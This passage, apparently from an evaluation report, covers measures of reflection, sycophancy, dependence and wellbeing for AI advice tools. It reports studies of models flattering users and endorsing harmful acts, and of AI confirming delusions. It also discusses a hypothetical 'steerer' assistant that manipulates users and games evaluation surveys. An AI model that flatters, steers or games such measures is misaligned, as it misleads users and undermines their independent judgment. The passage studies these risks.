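| 1 | One view | "I should go. It pays more, and only a coward would stay." |
| 3 | Several views, unconnected | "Going would help my career. Staying would help my partner." |
| 5 | Views connected | "The more often his father needs us, the less the raise is worth, because I'd spend it on travel." |
| 7 | An overall principle that organises the connections | "We take turns putting each other first. Whose turn it is depends on his father's health and my career, and moving now would change what I owe him later." |

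Passages in between get scores of 2, 4 or 6. Human scorers usually train until their scores correlate at about 0.85 with an expert's. In a well-known 1977 study, Suedfeld and Tetlock found less complexity in leaders' messages during crises that ended in war, such as the 1914 crisis, than in crises that ended peacefully, such as the Cuban missile crisis. This suggests that the measure picks up something important, but it doesn't show that simple thinking caused the wars, because leaders who had already decided to fight may have stopped discussing alternatives.

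A person can also make a sound decision and still get a low score for reasoning. If the woman learns that the promised promotion doesn't exist, "then I'm not going" scores 1, though it may be all she needs to say.

### Letting software do the scoring

Training human scorers takes time, so a large trial would probably use software such as AutoIC, which estimates integrative complexity from words and phrases. But users who had picked up phrases like "on the other hand" from a chatbot might score higher without thinking any differently.

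Language models can classify text by its meaning, but their classifications still need checking. In the follow-up to ReflectiMate, four models sorted users' explanations into the nine kinds. Their agreement with the human coder, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.42 to 0.50. Pairs of human coders in the 2025 study reached 0.79, but they used different categories, so the comparison is rough.

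*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a model compares arguments on the same topic in pairs. It judges their logic, their persuasiveness and how much they help to resolve a disagreement. Persuasiveness includes emotional appeal and the speaker's credibility, which the steerer might supply, so an evaluator using such a method would find the logic scores more useful than a combined total.

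### Asking users whether they reflected

Questionnaires take even less effort. *The Development and Validation of the Technology-Supported Reflection Inventory* (Bentvelzen, Niess and colleagues, 2021) presents nine statements that users rate from 1 to 7, for a total between 9 and 63. Three concern insight, such as whether the system has changed how users approach things. Three concern how easy and enjoyable it is to explore their personal data, and three concern comparing or discussing the data with other people.

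To check the scale, the researchers asked 56 people to imagine being Brian, the owner of a fitness tracker. Those who saw a dashboard with added questions about his data gave it 46.9 points on average, compared with 42.0 from those who saw the ordinary dashboard. This is fairly weak evidence of reflection, because nobody was looking at their own data. When 20 people rated their own devices twice, two weeks apart, the reliability coefficient was 0.73, but its interval was wide, from 0.42 to 0.88.

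The scale suits trackers better than conversations about jobs, and Bentvelzen and colleagues recommend developing less data-driven versions. Its insight statements are also biased towards change. If the woman thought hard and decided to stay as she was, she could truthfully disagree that the system had given her a wake-up call to change her life, while the steerer's users might agree enthusiastically.

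Researchers have not agreed on a better way to evaluate reflection. Bentvelzen and colleagues cite a 2014 review by Baumer and others that found no consensus on how to evaluate technology for reflection. Only 30 of the 76 papers it reviewed clearly defined reflection, and quantitative studies mostly measured user experience. Eleven years later, *Reflection Before Action* reported that there were still no established criteria for assessing people's reflections or the systems that support them. In *Reflective Computing*, Akhtar (2026) judged that only 12 of 134 interactive systems supported reflection beyond description. Akhtar chose the systems as notable examples, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

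### Good reasons for a bad preference

Even a perfect score for reasoning would not show that the resulting preference was good. A person can reason well from a false premise or skilfully defend what she already wanted. In the choice-blindness experiments, people gave reasons for choices they had never made. An articulate user who wants the job might earn a 7 for a rationalisation by acknowledging her partner's objections, explaining how they relate to her career and integrating everything into a principle that favours going.

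The evidence that balanced reflection improves decisions is also thin. Tarvirdians and colleagues cite a 2006 book about how companies develop leaders to support the value of combining emotional, cognitive and experiential perspectives. That book is weak evidence about personal decisions such as whether to have a child.

An assistant can also supply the reasoning itself. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot moderator that introduced missing arguments into group discussions. When participants knew the moderator was an AI, the diversity of arguments in their discussions rose by 8%, but they did not see the discussions as more open to a wide range of views. Adding arguments may well improve a discussion, but if an assistant gives the woman four reasons to stay and she repeats them a minute later, her argument repertoire rises by four whether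 or not she has considered any of them.

### Taking the assistant away

A better test is to score what users write later, without the assistant, about a related question. A week after the session, the woman might get fifteen minutes to write advice for a friend who has a job offer abroad and a mother about to have an operation. The question is similar enough for her to use what she learned, but a memorised paragraph about her own job won't answer it. Scorers who don't know which users had the assistant would count her reasons and rate how well she connects them. Everyone should have the same time and the same text box, since even a progress bar can affect how many reasons people give.

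Halpern's *Youth Apprenticeship in Reasoned Discourse* shows why this matters. Sixty-four young adolescents practised arguing about social issues online in 20 daily sessions. For some, a skilled adult secretly replaced a peer in half the dialogues. These students argued better in the dialogues, but only one kind of gain carried over to the essays they wrote alone.

It would also be useful to record where the reasons came from. In this invented trial, users discuss their own decision and write about a related one a week later:

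| Group | Reasons in the session | Reasons in later writing | Later reasons the assistant had not raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes alone | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Assistant asks questions | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Assistant supplies arguments | 12 | 7 | 3 |

If we score only the session, the assistant that supplies arguments looks by far the best. A week later, its users give no more reasons than users who answered questions, and most of their reasons came from the assistant. Those reasons can still be good. The woman may be glad that the assistant mentioned the cost of caring for an elderly parent, and her friend may need to hear about it too. But the last column helps show whether users can find considerations for themselves or have come to depend on the assistant.

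Users may also repeat an assistant's wording in their later writing, so scorers should interview them briefly about their reasons. Because skills often transfer poorly, a weak answer about the friend wouldn't prove that the woman had learned nothing about her own decision. The evaluator should also ask her afresh about that decision. If she writes only that his father has a few months to live and she wants them both to be there, a scorer who counts reasons will give her one point. A reader who knows her situation could instead judge whether she has missed anything that should change her mind.

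## Studies of flattery and disempowerment: whether the user still judges independently

A user who can give good reasons on her own may still not trust them until an assistant approves. Research on sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery from an AI) offers some of the best evidence on whether people keep judging for themselves.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy is. They gave three sets of prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

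| Prompts | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature | 6,560 | no comparison | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues summarise the first two rows by saying that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This must mean 49 percentage points, since people's rate for the Reddit posts was 0% and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero. The rates also exclude replies that took no clear side, which left only 885 replies from the typical model for the general requests.

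Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that most of the human replies came from Reddit, where people like to argue. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used paid online workers as the comparison for the Reddit posts. Maier and colleagues also found that in live chats about a donation, 87% of AI advisers affirmed the user's plan, openly or implicitly, compared with 47% of human advisers. They used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.5, so the problem persisted after GPT-4o.

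### What flattery does to users and their ratings

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a flattering or critical chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after flattery than after criticism.

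| Outcome | Imagined conflicts | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 and +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to return for similar advice | +0.83 and +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the flattering AI more. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologised or admitted fault after flattery and 75% after criticism.

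The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people often read neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't show how much of each gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been in the right. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some participants who became surer of themselves may have had good reason. But the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so people's views of their own conflicts depended partly on which chatbot they got.

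The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A flatterer could likewise make the woman with the job offer more confident by never mentioning her partner's father.

Users might not notice when an AI flatters them. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants rated the flattering and critical AIs as equally objective, perhaps because models often flatter in neutral, academic language. For example, when one user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, the model called his behaviour "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much.

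Satisfaction ratings would therefore rank the flattering assistant above the careful helper. Judging by the spread of ratings in the third experiment, a company comparing the two would need only about 150 ratings of each to have an 80% chance of detecting that users rated the flattering one higher in quality, and it would then release that one. A survey can still show whether users found an assistant slow or confusing, but not whether it improved their judgment.

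### Signs of lost judgment in 1.5 million conversations

Experiments show how an assistant can affect people, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such effects in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals what a user truly values, so they mainly rated the potential for each problem as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also looked for signs that the problem had occurred.

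| Category | A severe case | Conversations with signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | A user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | none found |
| Action distortion | A user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger language model, rated the rest. On a test set, over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

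Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common severe problem, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% for software development. A reflection aid would mostly be used for the riskier, personal topics.

Some users sent AI-drafted messages to romantic partners, former partners or relatives and soon regretted it. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Other users had accepted conspiracy theories that the AI endorsed, and had ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Most of these users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret.

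The absence of confirmed cases of distorted value judgment is only weak reassurance, because the researchers counted a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who has adopted the AI's view of her marriage may never recognise the harm, and someone who does is more likely to tell a friend than to reopen an old chat. In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the classifiers apparently flagged some cases, since Sharma and colleagues report how users rated them.

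They describe their rates of actual harm as probably a lower bound. Undercounting can also make a worse assistant look better. Suppose one assistant distorts the values of 100 users, 50 realise it, and five of those go back and say so. The evaluator finds five cases. A subtler assistant does the same to 400 users, but only 20 realise it and two say so. The evaluator finds two cases, so the second assistant appears safer even though it harmed four times as many users.

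Expressions of regret can also mislead in the other direction. Many of the regretted messages led to rejection or blocking, so some users may have disowned a message mainly because it failed. Luck in how things turn out affects answers to the regret questionnaire in the same way.

User ratings followed the same pattern. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was below average only for conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgments, and those signs often included regret.

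### Feeling free, using help, needing help and being able

An evaluator who asks whether the woman is still independent could be asking about four different things:

| What to measure | What it means | What it might look like for her |
|---|---|---|
| Felt autonomy | She feels the choice was hers | She says nobody pushed her to accept |
| Reliance | She uses the assistant when deciding | She asks it to check the contract because it saves her an hour |
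| Dependence | She needs it, or is uneasy without it | She won't answer the employer while the service is down |
| Ability to decide unaided | She can reach a considered decision without it | She could work through the offer alone, though she hasn't tried lately |

How often people use an assistant and how they feel about it don't always match how well they judge without it. People using an aid that steers them may feel completely free. Someone can use an assistant every day and manage well without it, and someone else can feel anxious without it but still decide sensibly.

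Losing a skill isn't always a loss of independence either. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They think losing a skill becomes a problem when people need it to see the world accurately, sense what matters to them or act on it. Working out whether to leave a city seems to require all three.

### Questionnaires about dependence

Researchers have written several questionnaires about dependence on AI, most of which draw on addiction research and cover symptoms such as preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) points out that such questionnaires could give the same score to someone who uses AI heavily to work faster and someone who uses it to cope with loneliness.

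Their own scale, the LLM-D12, separates the two. Six statements concern tasks and decisions, and six concern companionship. People answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). These are some of the statements, with the average answers of 386 people in Spain:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" | 2.52 |
| "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making" | 2.88 |
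| "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy" | 2.05 |
| "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" | 2.56 |

On average, participants disagreed with all four, even though the study accepted only people who used a language model almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one.

Answers within each half of the scale were fairly consistent (Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 and 0.85, where 1 is the maximum). Treating the halves as two separate dimensions also fit the data much better than treating them as one. The overall fit was less convincing, because the scale scored 0.10 on one common index, where lower is better, and Tran and colleagues had treated 0.08 as a poor fit when planning their sample. They argue that this index overstates misfit in simple models like theirs, and the fit was better on other indices.

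People with higher scores also tended to report more internet addiction and more trust in their main language model. These are self-reports, and the study did not test whether high scorers made worse decisions without AI. Someone who agrees that an assistant is their "go-to" might just have a sensible habit. An assistant could also lower its users' scores by often telling them how independent they are.

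Self-ratings may be a poor guide to how well people judge independently, as they are to how well people understand AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own understanding of AI with their test scores. The correlation was 0.055, with an interval from −0.047 to 0.156, so self-ratings explained almost none of the variation in scores. The three studies came from one research programme and didn't test personal decisions, but they are a good reason not to rely only on asking people whether they can still decide alone.

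### Reliance metrics that need a right answer

Researchers can also watch what people do with an AI's advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, nearly all the experiments had people answer a question alone, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. Appropriate reliance means telling the AI's correct advice from its incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Two common metrics are:

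- relative AI reliance = times the person switches to the AI's right answer / times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right
- relative self-reliance = times the person keeps a right answer / times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose the AI is right on 20 questions that a person first got wrong, and she switches to its answer on 14 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 0.7. If the AI is wrong on 10 questions that she first got right, and she keeps her own answer on 6, her relative self-reliance is 0.6.

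These metrics work well for questions with known answers. But if the woman first wants to stay and changes her mind after the assistant praises the new job, the evaluator can't score the change without knowing whether she should go. Researchers also count how often people agree with an AI or switch after hearing from it. These counts don't require a right answer, but as Raees and Papangelis stress, they measure only how much people rely on the AI, not whether they should. A reflection aid may also give no advice to compare with her choice.

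The metrics are still useful for the factual parts of a decision. An evaluator could give users a practice case about an invented person with a job offer and have the assistant misstate the rent in a few places. Users who checked the listing and corrected the figure would show some independence. Because the case is invented, nobody would base a real move on a false number.

### Preferring an adviser without following it

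Maier and colleagues' donation experiment shows how much people's opinion of an adviser can differ from its effect on what they do. Some of the 572 participants served as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers would carry out the winner's decision, so donating would cost the winner real money. Before deciding, participants talked to ChatGPT or another participant, or got no advice.

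| Advice | Average donation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From AI | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| From a person | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

People rated the AI about 0.9 standard deviations higher than human advisers on trustworthiness, and the gap was nearly as large for the quality of its advice. They also noticed that the AI agreed with them more, but this doesn't seem to have bothered them, since people who found an adviser more agreeable tended to find it less manipulative. Yet donations did not differ significantly between the groups.

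The AI's advice may still have affected donations. The results are compatible with it lowering them by about £10, or a third, compared with no advice, and the average could hide changes in opposite directions. But an evaluator who had only the ratings would have expected a large effect on behaviour, and none appeared. Users' opinions of an assistant can also understate its influence, as when people told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less but were no less swayed by it. Many people in a UK trial said they acted on a chatbot's personal advice, so an evaluator needs to measure both what users think of an assistant and what they do.

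The AI's suggestions may explain why donations were similar. When it proposed an amount to a participant, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model outside any conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. An evaluator therefore can't learn how an assistant will steer people by asking it what it would choose.

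### Choices that change nothing

Felt autonomy is easy to raise by giving people choices that don't matter. The steerer could ask the woman whether to start with the salary or the career prospects, whether she wants a list or a table, and how warm her acceptance email should sound. She could make a dozen such choices in an evening and sincerely say afterwards that she was in control throughout, even though every choice assumed she would take the job.

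In another part of their study, Sharma and colleagues used a language model to rate whether replies were disempowering. The model sometimes rated identical advice differently because one version included a phrase like "but you know best". If such a phrase can sway a model whose only task is to look for disempowerment, it could easily sway a tired user.

An evaluator can test for this by randomly giving half the steerer's users the extra choices and polite phrases while keeping everything else the same. Suppose felt autonomy rises from 4.9 to 5.8 out of 7, but 90% accept the offer in both groups. The higher score would then reflect the assistant's manners, since its influence on the decision didn't change. The evaluator would learn more by counting the moments when the user could have changed course, such as when the assistant asked what would make her stay, and checking whether the assistant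 followed up on her answer.

### A new decision without the assistant

The most direct test of whether people can still decide alone is to have them make a new decision of their own without help. Writing advice for a friend, as suggested earlier, tests whether they can find reasons. Making their own decision also tests whether they look for the information they need and can settle on a choice.

The decision should be real but small. A month after the sessions, for example, the evaluator could offer everyone a free place on one of three evening courses. Participants would first say what matters to them, such as keeping weekends free. The course descriptions would leave out some details, including the timetable, that participants could find with one click. The evaluator would then check whether people looked up the facts relevant to what they said they cared about, which doesn't require knowing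 which course is best for anyone.

Before choosing, participants also say whether they would give up £2 of their payment to use the assistant again. A random one in ten get what they asked for, so it pays to answer honestly, and the rest decide alone. The results might look like this invented example:

| Group | Feel able to decide alone (1–7) | Looked up a fact they needed | Would pay for the assistant |
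|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 4.9 | 52% | 12% |
| Careful helper | 4.8 | 64% | 15% |
| Flatterer | 5.8 | 41% | 34% |

The flatterer's users feel the most capable, check the least and most want the assistant back. Willingness to pay for the assistant is hard to interpret by itself, since people also pay for things that are merely useful, but it is more worrying in a group that does worse alone. A trial would need about 260 people deciding alone in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point difference between the careful helper's users and people who had no assistant.

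The delay matters because people may imitate an assistant's questions for an hour without having learned to ask them. The evaluator should also give everyone a similar task before the trial, to see whether the groups already differed. Some people will do badly because they don't care much about evening courses, but random assignment should spread them evenly across the groups.

A single session with an assistant is unlikely to weaken anyone's ability to decide, so a trial that finds no harm after one session can't rule out harm from a year of daily use. To test for that, an evaluator would have to assign people to use the assistant or go without it for months. Many in the comparison group would use another chatbot, so the evaluator would also have to record which chatbots each person used.

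## The UK trial of personal advice from AI: whether people's lives went better

The woman with the job offer wants a good life as well as a well-considered decision, so an evaluator could ask how she is doing some time after she used the assistant. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and their colleagues did this with a large group of people. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports that most people acted on a chatbot's advice but were no better off a few weeks later than people who had chatted with it about their hobbies.

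The 2,302 participants roughly matched the UK adult population. Each chose one of three areas (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they thought they had taken the wrong career path. The researchers randomly assigned 2,046 of them to discuss a problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and the other 256 to discuss a hobby or interest with it for the same amount of time. About 95% came back two to three weeks later.

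People with a problem to discuss got one of eight versions of the chatbot. The versions differed in whether the safety instructions were brief or detailed, whether the advice was general or specific, and whether the chatbot had access to personal information such as the user's demographics and survey answers.

At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. Giving the chatbot personal information raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two features made no clear difference. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and 62% of those with the most severe problems said they had done what the chatbot suggested.

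The share of participants who followed the advice was lowest for careers, at 64.8%, compared with 70.5% for relationships and 73.0% for health. All three are below the overall 75.6%, so the researchers probably calculated them from a different set of participants. These figures are self-reported, and "following advice" could mean anything from updating a CV to resigning. Even so, we can't assume the woman would ignore bad advice from an assistant.

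### No lasting difference from a chat about hobbies

Luettgau and colleagues combined answers to 90 questions about mood, anxiety, depression, physical symptoms, work and social life into one wellbeing score. If they scaled it in the usual way, one point is about one standard deviation. The table shows differences in how much the score changed from its level before the conversation, with 95% intervals.

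| Comparison | Straight after the chat | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, compared with hobbies | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Personalised advice, compared with hobbies | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Followed advice or not, advice groups | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | +0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followed advice or not, hobby group | +0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | +0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

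People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than people who discussed a hobby. Luettgau and colleagues describe this in their abstract as advice temporarily reducing wellbeing, but in their discussion they attribute it to a brief lift from talking about hobbies. The gap had closed by the follow-up, when personalised advice did 0.05 points better than advice without personal information, but no better than the hobby chat.

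The last two rows could easily mislead. Users who followed the assistant's advice ended up happier than users who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. The difference may therefore come from the kind of person who follows advice, or who likes to report good news. A developer could still truthfully advertise the first result on its own.

An average can also hide people who got much worse, so the researchers counted how many moved into the clinical range on short screens for depression and anxiety, or had a clear rise in symptoms. About 6–8% of people in each condition did. But the hobby group had only 256 people, so the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about five percentage points. The researchers also added a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, which ordinary chatbot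 users would not have had.

### What the trial leaves open

The interval makes an average benefit much above 0.04 standard deviations unlikely. So compared with a conversation about hobbies, a single conversation of this kind did not noticeably improve most people's lives within three weeks.

As with average regret, though, a large benefit to a few people would barely change the average. If one participant in ten gained 0.3 standard deviations, the average would rise by 0.03, which is inside the interval. Judging by the interval's width, a trial would need about 3,000 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting that rise. An evaluator could make the benefit easier to detect by recruiting only people with a pending decision, since it would then be less diluted.

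The follow-up was also early for measuring anything but small changes. The woman might still be working out her notice three weeks after using the assistant. And many of the 90 questions covered things, such as bodily symptoms, that a good decision about a job would affect slowly or not at all.

The trial's biggest gap for this report is that it tested advice rather than non-directive reflection. GPT-4o's instructions were to help users overcome their issues, in some versions like a good friend and in others like a skilled counsellor or doctor. The detailed safety instructions, which included helping users "think deeply" and making decisions collaboratively, came closest to describing a reflection aid. The model gave slightly less advice as a result. Wellbeing was no different with these instructions, but the chatbot was still advising people.

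The model dates from May 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the advice and the hobby chat may both have helped a little, or neither may have helped. The trial is therefore weak evidence about a careful helper, but it gives good reason to doubt that talking a problem over with a popular chatbot improves people's lives by default.

### What happened when a coin decided

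The effect of a bigger life change on wellbeing might be easier to detect. But people who quit their jobs differ from people who stay, and researchers can't make anyone quit. To get around this, Levitt (2016), in *Heads or Tails*, set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. In most cases heads meant making a change, such as quitting a job or moving, and tails meant carrying on as before. Levitt surveyed people two and six months later, asking what they had done and how happy they were on a scale from 1 to 10. The website recorded 22,511 usable tosses.

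Nobody had to obey the coin, but some people did. On important decisions, those who got heads were 11 percentage points more likely to make a change. Because the coin was random, the two groups should have been alike beforehand, so a later difference in happiness is evidence about the effect of changing. Levitt estimated that effect as

effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

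The division is necessary because most people would have done the same thing whichever way the coin landed. At six months, Levitt's estimate of 2.15 points corresponds to a difference of about 0.24 points between the heads and tails groups, divided by 0.112. These are the six-month results in the working paper, with intervals calculated from its standard errors:

| Decision | Extra share who changed after heads | How much happier changers were than others | Estimated effect of changing | 95% interval |
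|---|---|---|---|---|
| All important decisions | 11 points | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| Quitting a job | 7 points | 1.9 | 5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 |
| Moving | 9 points | 0.8 | 3.2 | −2.3 to 8.6 |

The overall estimate is large, about one standard deviation. The figures for single decisions are much less reliable, because the calculation divides by the coin's effect on what people did, which is small. Two months after the toss, the coin had changed the share of people who moved by only 0.4 percentage points, so the formula gave a benefit from moving of 56 points on a ten-point scale. The figure for quitting a job is also hard to take literally, since it would require an unhappy worker to go from about 3 to 8.

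Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about big changes. The evidence applies most directly to people who were undecided enough to let a coin influence them. Participants were also mostly young, male and highly educated, and most had come to the study through media connected with Levitt's Freakonomics books and podcast. Only 8,159 completed the six-month survey. Judging by reports from friends and relatives whom some participants had named, people who followed the coin were six or seven percentage points more likely to respond than people who ignored it.

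People reported their own happiness, and those who had left a partner or a job might not have wanted to admit that it went badly. Friends also rated people who made changes as happier, which is some reassurance, but there were too few of these ratings to check the estimates based on the coin. The method also assumes that the coin affected happiness only through what people did. If heads made someone feel permitted to want a change, or tails made her resent staying, the estimate would be wrong.

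The timing of the follow-up may also matter. At two months, the estimated effect of an important change was 0.55 points, which could easily be due to chance. A clear benefit appeared only at six months, though the intervals for the two estimates overlap, so the effect may not have grown. If important changes do take months to help, a follow-up after two or three weeks would miss most of the benefit.

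The coin-toss result is also a problem for using wellbeing to test a reflection aid. The tosses took no account of people's values or reasons, yet people whose toss came up in favor of an important change were happier on average. If Levitt's estimate is even roughly right, an assistant that urged every hesitant user to quit might produce better wellbeing scores than the careful helper. Those users might really benefit, but their scores would not show that the assistant had helped anyone form a preference.

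The published version, Levitt (2020), adds questions about satisfaction with the decision itself. People whose coin toss came up in favor of change were substantially more likely to say they had made the right decision and would make it again. So later endorsement can also rise after a recommendation made without considering the person.

### Choosing the option with less happiness

People sometimes choose what they expect to make them less happy, so someone's wellbeing could fall even when an aid has helped her act on her values. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 2,699 people in the United States pairs of imaginary options. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed about six. Participants said which option they thought they would choose and which they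 thought would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

People's choices matched their predictions of what would make them happier 83% of the time on average. The mismatches followed a pattern, although careless answers alone could produce that many. When one option paid more, people were more likely to choose it than to predict that it would make them happier. Expected happiness was the best single predictor of choices, but sense of purpose, control over life, family happiness and social status also helped explain them. Agreement was lowest in scenarios that resembled decisions students considered important in their own lives.

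Some of these choices could be mistakes. Benjamin and colleagues discuss an earlier theory that people choosing between options give too much weight to things they can count, such as pay, and too little to how they will feel. If so, a good reflection aid would bring choices closer to expected happiness. But if the woman turns down the job to help care for her partner's father, expecting a miserable year but believing it is the right thing to do, it would be odd to call her choice a mistake. We can't tell from the study how many of the mismatches were mistakes, and all its choices were hypothetical.

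The results also depend on which kind of wellbeing an evaluator measures. Experienced wellbeing is how people feel as they go about their days. Life satisfaction is their judgment of their life as a whole, and in this study it predicted choices better than questions about happiness did. During her year of caring for the father, the woman might feel exhausted most evenings and still say she is satisfied with her life as a whole, so an evaluator who measured only one kind of wellbeing would miss the other.

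### Getting used to the result

Wellbeing also reflects how well people adjust to what they chose. Dialysis patients, for example, report a better quality of life than healthy people expect. If the woman would adapt to either city within a year or two, her wellbeing would end up much the same whichever she picked, and the survey would show little difference between a good choice and a poor one. She might even adapt to something she ought to change, such as having no close friends nearby.

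People may be happier with a choice they cannot reverse. In an experiment published in 2002, Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert let photography students keep one of two prints they had made. Students who had no option to swap prints ended up liking theirs more than students who did, although people did not expect this to matter. Choosing a photograph is very different from choosing a city, but the finding suggests another way for an assistant to raise satisfaction. The assistant could encourage the woman to sign the contract that evening and give up her flat, whereas a careful helper would ask whether the employer would let her try the job for three months first.

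### When lower wellbeing is a warning

Wellbeing still matters. If a trial is large enough for luck in people's outcomes to average out, and users of an aid are still worse off a year later than a randomly assigned comparison group, the evaluator should want to know why. People do choose purpose over happiness, but a developer could use that to excuse almost any bad result.

One check is to ask users, before they decide, how satisfied they expect to be. Suppose a year later the aid's users average 6.6 out of 10 for life satisfaction and the comparison group averages 7.0. If the aid's users had predicted 6.6, and many had explained that they would be caring for a relative, the lower score is roughly what they chose. If they had predicted 7.3, they misjudged something, and the evaluator should read the conversations to see whether the assistant could have raised it.

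An assistant could distort this check by persuading users to expect hardship, so the evaluator should ask for predictions before the session as well as after it. Asking other people who live with the consequences would also help. The woman's score might be fine while her partner, who gave up his job and now spends weekends on trains to visit his father, is much worse off.

### Cheering people up before the survey

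A pleasant conversation just before a wellbeing survey can raise the score. In the UK trial, people who spent 20 minutes discussing hobbies scored 0.09 points higher on a survey taken straight afterwards than people who spent 20 minutes discussing personal problems. An evaluator who relied only on that survey would have recommended the hobby chat, although it did no more good than advice in the following weeks. The trial didn't test a flattering assistant, but one that told users how well they were handling everything would probably do well on the same survey.

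Waiting a few weeks removes this advantage only if the woman is no longer in contact with the assistant by then. As with regret, a warm message just before the follow-up survey could temporarily raise her score, which would look like a lasting improvement.

The evaluator could instead text her at random moments over two weeks to ask how she feels right then, keeping the times hidden from the assistant. Levitt cites Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger's view that happiness reports are best when they depend as little as possible on judgment and memory, and these answers would depend very little on either. The evaluator could also record when she last used the assistant. If her mood is good only in the hours after a conversation, she may enjoy talking to the assistant without it having helped her decide where to live.

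## The "correct voting" experiments: finding a substitute for a person's real values

A wellbeing survey can't show whether the woman's choice fitted her values, because the evaluator has no right answer to compare it with. Some researchers have tried to construct a substitute for a person's real values, called a proxy ground truth. This might be the choice the woman would make if fully informed, the verdict of an expert panel, or the output of a computer model of her.

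The best-developed example comes from political science. Lau and Redlawsk (1997), in *Voting Correctly*, proposed that people vote correctly if they choose the candidate they would have chosen with full information. This definition suits a reflection aid because it doesn't assume that one candidate is best for everyone, so two neighbours can vote for opposing candidates and both be correct.

### Letting people correct their own votes

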